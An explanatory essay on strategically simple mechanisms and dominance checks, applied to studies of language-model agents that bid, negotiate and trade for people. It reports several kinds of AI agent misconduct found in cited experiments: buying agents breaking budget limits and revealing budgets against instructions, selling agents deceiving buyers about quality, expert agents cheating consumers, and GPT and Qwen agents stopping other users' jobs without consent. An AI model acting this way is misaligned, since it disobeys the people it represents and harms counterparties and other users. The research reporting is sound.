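Strategy-proof rules can be too rigid even for people who understand them. Suppose a designer wants to help a seller and a buyer trade a bicycle, without subsidising them or forcing either to trade at a loss. According to *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2018), the only strategy-proof way is to post a price that each can accept or refuse. If the bicycle is worth $20 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, a posted price of $70 prevents a worthwhile trade.

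Börgers and Li suggest setting a price cap instead. The seller may ask for any price up to $70, and the buyer then accepts or refuses. The buyer should accept any price below what the bicycle is worth to him. The seller has no dominant strategy, but she can work out a good price from her beliefs about the buyer's value. If he is equally likely to value the bicycle at $40, $60 or $80, and accepts when he is indifferent, her average profits are:

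- asking $70: 1/3 × $50 = $16.67
- asking $60: 2/3 × $40 = $26.67
- asking $40: $20

So she asks $60, and two of the three kinds of buyer get the bicycle instead of one.

A mechanism is *strategically simple* if people can choose well using only their beliefs about the others' preferences and the certainty that the others avoid weakly dominated strategies. They don't have to think about what others believe about them. An auction in which a buyer and a seller name prices at the same time is not strategically simple, because the seller's best price depends on what the buyer expects her to ask, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to offer, and so on.

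As in the ten-coin game, the buyer could get a better offer if the seller knew he would refuse high prices. Because she is certain he will accept any worthwhile offer, her calculation is simple, but he has no bargaining power. Under the posted price, neither of them can influence the menu in this way.

Voting has a similar weakness. With three or more possible outcomes, the only strategy-proof voting rules make one voter a dictator. One of Börgers and Li's strategically simple alternatives lets one person pick two options and has the others vote between them. Each voter should then vote for the option she prefers, but this easy choice doesn't protect voters from whoever picks the options. If the chair of the committee in Ali and colleagues' example picks the pair, she can offer w and x. Voters 1 and 3 then choose w, and she gets her favourite in a single vote, although all three voters prefer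 z to w.

### Assuming only that people avoid dominated strategies

A designer can assume still less about participants, namely that they avoid weakly dominated strategies but may do anything else. The economist Matthew Jackson showed in 1992 that this assumption can seem more powerful than it should. Suppose a participant may name any positive whole number n and then receives 1 − 1/n dollars. Each number is worse than the next, so every choice is dominated and an agent that rejects dominated choices has nothing left to pick. With endless sequences of improving options like this, a designer can rule out any behaviour she dislikes and achieve almost any goal on paper. Jackson therefore studied *bounded* mechanisms, in which every dominated strategy has an undominated one that dominates it.

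Yamashita (2014), in *Implementation in Weakly Undominated Strategies, with Applications to Auctions and Bilateral Trade*, asks what a designer can guarantee under this assumption. Two bidders who value a lamp at $10 and $7 show why the answer is often modest. Suppose they bid in whole dollars and a coin toss settles ties:

| Auction | Undominated bids | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | $10 and $7 | $7 |
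| Winner pays own bid | $1 to $9 and $1 to $6 | Anything from $1 to $9 |

Bidders with accurate beliefs about each other might pay the seller just as much in the second auction, but a seller who relies only on dominance can't count on more than $1. In the paper's published version (2015), Yamashita finds that a second-price auction gives the best guarantee when values are private, and a posted price gives the best guarantee for trade between a buyer and a seller, under certain conditions on the designer's beliefs about their values.

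Giving up on predictions can also help the designer. *Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* argues that a designer may do better with a mechanism that isn't simple, no matter how confused participants choose. For example, a designer who wants as many worthwhile trades as possible could use a price cap of $70 instead of a posted price of $70. A seller who avoids dominated prices will then ask for something between her own value and $70. Every buyer who would have paid $70 still buys, and others may buy too, so the cap is never worse than the posted price and sometimes better. This is compatible with Yamashita's result, because the seller might always ask for $70, so the cap guarantees no more than the posted price does.

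### Language models as bidders and applicants

Zhu and colleagues tested whether rules that help people also help language models. They chose four models that understood the tasks but still made mistakes: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. In each auction, three copies of a model bid for an item, and each copy had its own independent value for it between $0 and $49. The copies either submitted sealed second-price bids or decided whether to stay in at each step as the price rose. In the matching task, four model "students" ranked four schools under deferred acceptance.

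The models often failed to play the dominant strategy. Across the sealed second-price auctions, including those with extra advice, more than 60% of bids were above or below the item's value, sometimes by only ten cents. People tend to bid too much in such auctions, but the models bid too little on average. The rising price brought all four closer to the item's value:

| Model | Average sealed bid minus value | With a rising price |
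|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The models couldn't see when their rivals dropped out, so that information can't explain the improvement. Their written plans suggest a different reason. The most common plan for a sealed bid was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o bid 82–88% of the value on average whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. It seems to have used the same approach for all three menus, though it suits only the first.

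Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed bids and full rankings but added advice to the instructions. The table shows the average distance between bid and value, and the share of pairs of schools that the models put in the wrong order:

| Added text | Error in bids | Error in school rankings |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.20 | 4.2% |
| Sets out what happens in each case | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| Explains why truthful play is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
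| Asks what the others will do | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| Asks what the others expect the model to do | $3.87 | 9.1% |
| Tells the model to be averse to risk | $4.71 | 18.8% |

The safety text explained to bidders that their bid decides whether they win, not what they pay, and to students that a rejection only sends them on to their next choice. Thinking about other participants is pointless in a strategy-proof mechanism, and asking the models to do it mostly made them perform worse. The evidence for the two helpful texts in auctions is weaker than the averages suggest, because neither effect remains significant at the 5% level after correcting for all 20 texts tested.

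The models bid better without explaining their bids better. After the safety text, bids improved in all four models, but none of the 600 plans repeated the text's main point. After another text, with a request to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that mentioned the worst case rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed.

When students were asked about one school at a time, Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors, Gemma made 3 in 210 decisions and Claude made 16 in 194. Zhu and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with the errors in full rankings, because a single wrong answer is a different kind of error from a wrongly ordered pair.

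More capable models have largely overcome these problems. Under the standard rules, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the item's value by an average of three cents. However, two of them were misled when the rules described the highest rival bid as the "price to win", in the style of Gonczarowski and colleagues' menu descriptions, which are meant to make it clear that truthful bidding is safe. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, because it often mistook the auction for one in which winners pay their own bids and correctly worked out how to bid in that kind of auction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

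Advice that truthful play is safe helps only if the rules make it safe. A seller who charges winners their full bids could give the same advice, and a model that followed it would bid $40 for an item worth $40 and gain nothing. In an auction with a rising price, the model doesn't have to rely on the seller's advice, because it can drop out before the price exceeds the item's value.

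## AI agents that bargain and trade for people

The rules of a rising-price auction protect the bidder, but an AI agent haggling over a used car usually has no such protection, and the seller may be using an agent too. Several research groups tested pairings of buyer and seller agents in 2025 and 2026.

One possible safeguard is a *dominance check*, a program that reviews each deal before the agent accepts it. The program blocks the deal if walking away or taking another open offer would be better whatever else is true. How useful the check is depends on what kind of mistakes agents make.

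### Deals worse than no deal

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models haggle over 50 real products, such as cars, homes and electronic devices. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the budget. Budgets ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price. The researchers told sellers never to sell below cost and buyers never to exceed the budget. Some models often broke these limits:

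| Model | Went over budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

A seller who accepts $900 for something that cost $1,000 would have been $100 better off walking away, whatever the buyer's budget was. The sale is strictly dominated, and a check that compares the price with the cost would block it. A purchase over budget is also dominated if the budget is the most that the product is worth to the user. If the budget is only a spending cap, the agent has disobeyed, but the user may still have paid less than the product is worth to them.

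Newer models rarely make such deals. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each, using a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. In 600 of each model's negotiations, the highest price the buyer could accept was below the lowest the seller could accept. The other side was a program that never went past its own limit, so any deal would have gone past the model's. Twelve models made no deals in these negotiations, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one.

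### Policies that the other side can exploit

Buyers in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues sometimes paid more than the retail price, mostly when their budget was 20% above it. In the transcripts, the seller asked for the budget early on, the buyer revealed it, and the seller then quoted a price close to it. The buyers had been instructed not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid in this way.

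A dominance check would block a purchase above the retail price if the product is still on sale at that price. But suppose the retail price is $1,000, the seller's cost is $700 and the buying agent reveals a budget of $900. The seller can now ask for $900. If the product is worth more than that to the user, buying it is better than walking away, so the check approves the deal, even though the agent might have got the product for $750. The agent's mistake was revealing the budget, which the check doesn't cover because it applies only to purchases.

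Buyers also got smaller discounts when they had more to spend, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across the five budgets. Part of this difference is automatic, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. But Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. A seller who guesses that a customer is rich can exploit this even if the customer's agent never mentions a budget.

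Sellers can also exploit an agent's habit of accepting early offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, ask them questions and pay for one of the orders they propose. A purchase satisfies a customer only if it includes every item and amenity the customer asked for. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave businesses 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

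If two suitable proposals are open at once, taking the more expensive one is dominated. But an agent that accepts the first proposal before the second arrives never gets to choose between them. Accepting the first may be sensible in a single case, because the next could be worse. But a policy of doing so gives businesses a reason to compete on speed instead of price, which leads to worse proposals.

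When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning. An agent could have done better by ignoring everything after the third result. Bansal and colleagues suspect that talking to more unsuitable businesses brings in more poor proposals early on. When they instead gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

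### Poor choices among acceptable deals

Most of the losses in these tests came from deals that a dominance check would approve. Suppose a seller would take as little as $40 for a lamp and a buyer would pay as much as $60. Every price in between is better for both than no deal, and the two sides have $20 to divide. TERMS-Bench measures how much of this gain a model wins for its own side:

| Agent | Possible deals reached | Share of the gain when it reached a deal |
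|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| Fixed rule that gives up 30% of its remaining room with each offer | 99.9% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% |

With these shares, Claude Opus 4.6 would buy the lamp for about $46 and Doubao for about $49.50. Neither price is dominated.

The models had trouble using what they learned about the other side. The program they bargained with had a hidden limit, degree of urgency and bargaining stance. In some versions its messages contained honest clues about its stance, and in others they revealed almost nothing. All 13 models captured less of the gain when the messages were informative, by about one to six percentage points. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led models to concede too much and that pressure led them to make poor moves. They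 also gave Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities of the program's hidden traits after each round, but this closed only 1% of the gap between the model and the best possible policy.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar problem when both sides were copies of the same model, Qwen3-235B. The copies negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each side had its own random priorities. In some trials, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other wanted. They ran 100 trials of each kind and scored results from 0, where an agent might as well walk away, to 1, its ideal contract:

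| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller didn't gain, and its small loss could be chance. The informed agents seem to have understood the information, since they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly in their written reasoning. But sellers then conceded what buyers wanted without asking for enough in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead.

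The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues tried to improve the outcomes by requiring agents to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they did reach were no more efficient.

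Prices are also hard to set against rivals that adapt. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had a language model sell to 24 customers with hidden tastes for about 79 rounds. Its three rivals were programs that raised their price to a customer after making a sale and lowered it after losing one. The rules barred bids below cost, so the models could not make the most obvious kind of dominated offer. Even so, the best of 11 models earned less than a third of what it could have earned with full knowledge of customers' tastes and rivals' bids.

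The most common mistake among the better models was charging too little. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 77.9% of sales and earned $2,614, while Claude Opus 4.6 won only 67.8% but earned $2,976 because it made more on each sale. Winning too cheaply also makes the next round more competitive, because rivals who lose a sale cut their prices. A comparison within one round leaves out this effect.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a seller has a limited number of messages to divide among several buyers with hidden budgets. Leading models, acting as the seller, tended to pursue whoever made the highest early bid instead of finding out whether someone else could pay more. A model that the researchers trained on the profit from its deals learned to question more buyers and earned substantially more.

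### Sellers who know more than buyers

In the examples so far, the buyer knew what it was buying, but a patient or a car owner often can't tell which treatment or repair is necessary. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such markets with four experts and four consumers, all run by GPT-5.1. A consumer has either a small or a big problem, both equally likely, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only a small problem, while a full treatment costs 6 and solves either. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the consumer.

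In one version, experts must charge for the treatment they actually provide. Suppose expert A charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the full one, while expert B charges 3 and 6. The consumer's gain would be as follows:

| | Small problem | Big problem |
|---|---|---|
| A, treating honestly | 7 | 3 |
| B, treating honestly | 7 | 4 |
| B, always giving the cheap treatment | 7 | −3 |

The consumer gains 5 on average from A and only 2 from a selfish B, even though B weakly dominates A in the first two rows. A makes the same profit on both treatments, so it has no reason to cheat. B makes a profit of 1 on the cheap treatment and nothing on the full one, so a selfish B always gives the cheap one. A dominance check that compared listed prices would recommend the wrong expert because, as in the parked-car case, it would miss that choosing B changes which treatment the consumer gets.

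GPT-5.1 made this kind of mistake. The consumers focused on how high the prices were and gave little weight to the incentives those prices gave the expert. In single encounters, most markets broke down because consumers stayed away. Over 16 rounds, most consumers took part, but experts kept cheating unless instructed to care about others. Letting consumers identify experts from earlier rounds had only small and inconsistent effects. Requiring experts to solve the problem worked much better, because consumers no longer had to predict what the expert would do.

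Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, studied a similar problem in online shopping, with GPT-4o as both buyer and seller. Sellers could advertise low-quality goods as high-quality ones, and buyers rated them afterwards. With ratings alone, sellers found ways to deceive buyers. They did so less when they could also back a claim with a deposit, which they would lose if the claim proved false.

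The deposit works by changing which options dominate. Suppose a product advertised as high quality sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a poor imitation costs $2. A seller whose product will sell either way earns $4 by being honest and $8 by cheating. Now suppose the seller posts a $7 deposit, which goes to any buyer who pays $1 to prove the claim false. A cheated buyer gains $6 by complaining, so complaining dominates staying silent. The seller can therefore expect to earn only $1 by cheating. But sellers in this market could choose whether to post a deposit, so buyers also had to be wary of those who didn't.

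### A trial with real goods

Agents have also traded for real people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a market for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then negotiated with one another without asking anyone for approval. In the market where the employees went on to exchange the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

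Anthropic ran three other markets for comparison. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

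People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Users can tell whether a deal is better than nothing, but they can't see the better deal that another agent would have made.

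Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of users who did so. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A dominance check could have blocked that purchase only if the agent had known about the first snowboard.

The trial's participants were colleagues, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive, so the trial doesn't show how agents would cope with professional sellers who study them. Some firms already use automated negotiation. Liu and colleagues mention that Walmart uses it to sign contracts with thousands of its smaller suppliers.

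### One agent each or one agent for everyone

Agents can also spoil one another's menus without meaning to. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested groups of users who share something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared a team in which each user had their own agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. The study covered five models and 77 scenarios. The table shows results for two of the models when team members could send each other messages, as a percentage of the best possible result:

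| Shared resource | Claude Opus 5, one agent for all | One agent each | Claude Sonnet 5, one agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Time to test and merge software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

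Selfishness explains only part of this. In the computing task, many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents did stop or shrink other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, but Opus 5 agents never did. In the group bookings, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for that agent to read it before ordering.

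The coordinator can compare plans for the whole group, as John and David do when they agree to waive their pizza vetoes. Checking each agent's own options for dominance would not solve the problem, because an early order may be good for that agent's user.

Changes other than adding a coordinator also helped. When the booking system blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded on a second try, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% with a coordinator.

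These scenarios left room for useful compromises. A buyer and a seller who are only dividing $20 have less reason to share an agent, and each would worry that it favoured the other. Current systems may also be poorly suited to acting for both sides. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most systems treat one dominant user's instructions as the only authority.

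### What a deployer can decide

Whoever deploys an agent can influence who chooses its options. If the agent considers only one platform's search results, the platform chooses them. In the Microsoft market, it made a large difference whether agents saw three well-chosen businesses or a hundred. The deployer can also make the agent collect offers until a deadline before it accepts any. The agent can then compare competing offers for dominance, and businesses gain nothing by replying first. However, a good offer may expire while the agent waits.

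The deployer also decides whether sellers can see the agent's limit, and whether the agent may commit to a limit below what the purchase is worth. Suppose a lamp is worth $60 to the user, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be $40 or $49. The seller sees the agent's limit and asks for exactly that much, as long as it covers the cost. The user then gains:

| Limit that the seller sees | Seller's cost is $40 | Seller's cost is $49 | Average |
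|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $45 | $15 | $0 | $7.50 |

As a policy, a limit of $50 strictly dominates a limit of $60, even though it means refusing to buy the lamp for $55, which would be better than not getting it. As with the ten coins, this holds only if sellers respond to the limit. If a seller has already committed to charging $55, the $50 limit prevents a deal that both sides would have preferred to no deal.

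Hiding the limit avoids such clashes, but the agent then has to keep it secret. Many of the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment revealed their budgets despite instructions not to. It would be safer to withhold the true limit from the part of the system that talks to the seller and let a separate program approve or reject the final price.

Random choice can help when a seller gains by predicting what the agent will do. For example, an agent could randomly vary how long it waits before accepting an offer. But it shouldn't choose at random between a fair offer and a worse one, because that would cost the user money.

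Whether an agent should learn while it trades is harder to decide. A seller can give a learning buyer bargains at first and raise prices later, as in the advertising example. But an agent that stops learning can't follow changes in the market. In the pricing test by Ahmed and colleagues, half the customers changed their tastes partway through without warning. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved fastest before the change, raising their sales by 40 percentage points or more over the first 30 rounds, but they were among the worst at adjusting afterwards. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent revise its beliefs about prices and quality, but not its spending limits or its rules about what to reveal.

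Finally, the deployer has to choose opponents to test the agent against. The program in TERMS-Bench follows fixed rules, so the deployer can tell exactly why a model lost money, but not what a determined seller could learn about it. The rivals in Ahmed and colleagues' study adjust their prices but not their products. Ordinary language models may be too accommodating to reveal an agent's weaknesses, as the sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study were. Liu and colleagues' trained seller suggests a harder test, in which the deployer trains an opponent to make as much money as possible from the agent before anyone else does.

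### Published policies and many copies

Users and regulators may want to know how an agent bargains, for instance to check that it doesn't give worse service to some customers or take payments from sellers. But if the policy is published, sellers also learn what the agent will accept. If the rule is to accept any price up to 90% of the budget, a seller who can estimate the budget can ask for about 90% of it.

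Some policies still work when everyone knows them, such as a random patrol schedule or a commitment to refuse high prices. A deployer can therefore publish an agent's general rules and keep each user's limits private. An auditor can inspect whatever is unpublished in confidence, along with records of what the agent did.

Secrecy is weak protection if thousands of people use the same agent, because a seller can get a copy and experiment on it. Suppose it costs a seller $10,000 to find wording that makes an agent pay 50 cents too much. If the agent has 1,000 users who each buy once, the trick earns $500 and isn't worth finding. With a million users, it earns $500,000. A small weakness can therefore matter much more in a popular agent than in one person.

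Copies of one agent also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In Erlei and Meub's markets, business was much more concentrated among a few experts than in similar experiments with people. If all the copies favour the same seller, that seller may run out of stock or gain the power to raise its prices. Adding randomness helps only if each copy draws its own random numbers.

But sharing a policy can also make refusals more credible. When one person turns down an unfair price, the seller learns little about the next customer. If a million copies of an agent follow the same rule, the seller can learn from a few refusals what to expect from all of them, so only a few users have to lose a deal to establish the reputation. Each of those users would have been better off accepting the offer. If the deployer lets users make exceptions, many will, and sellers will learn that it is worth asking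 for unfair prices.
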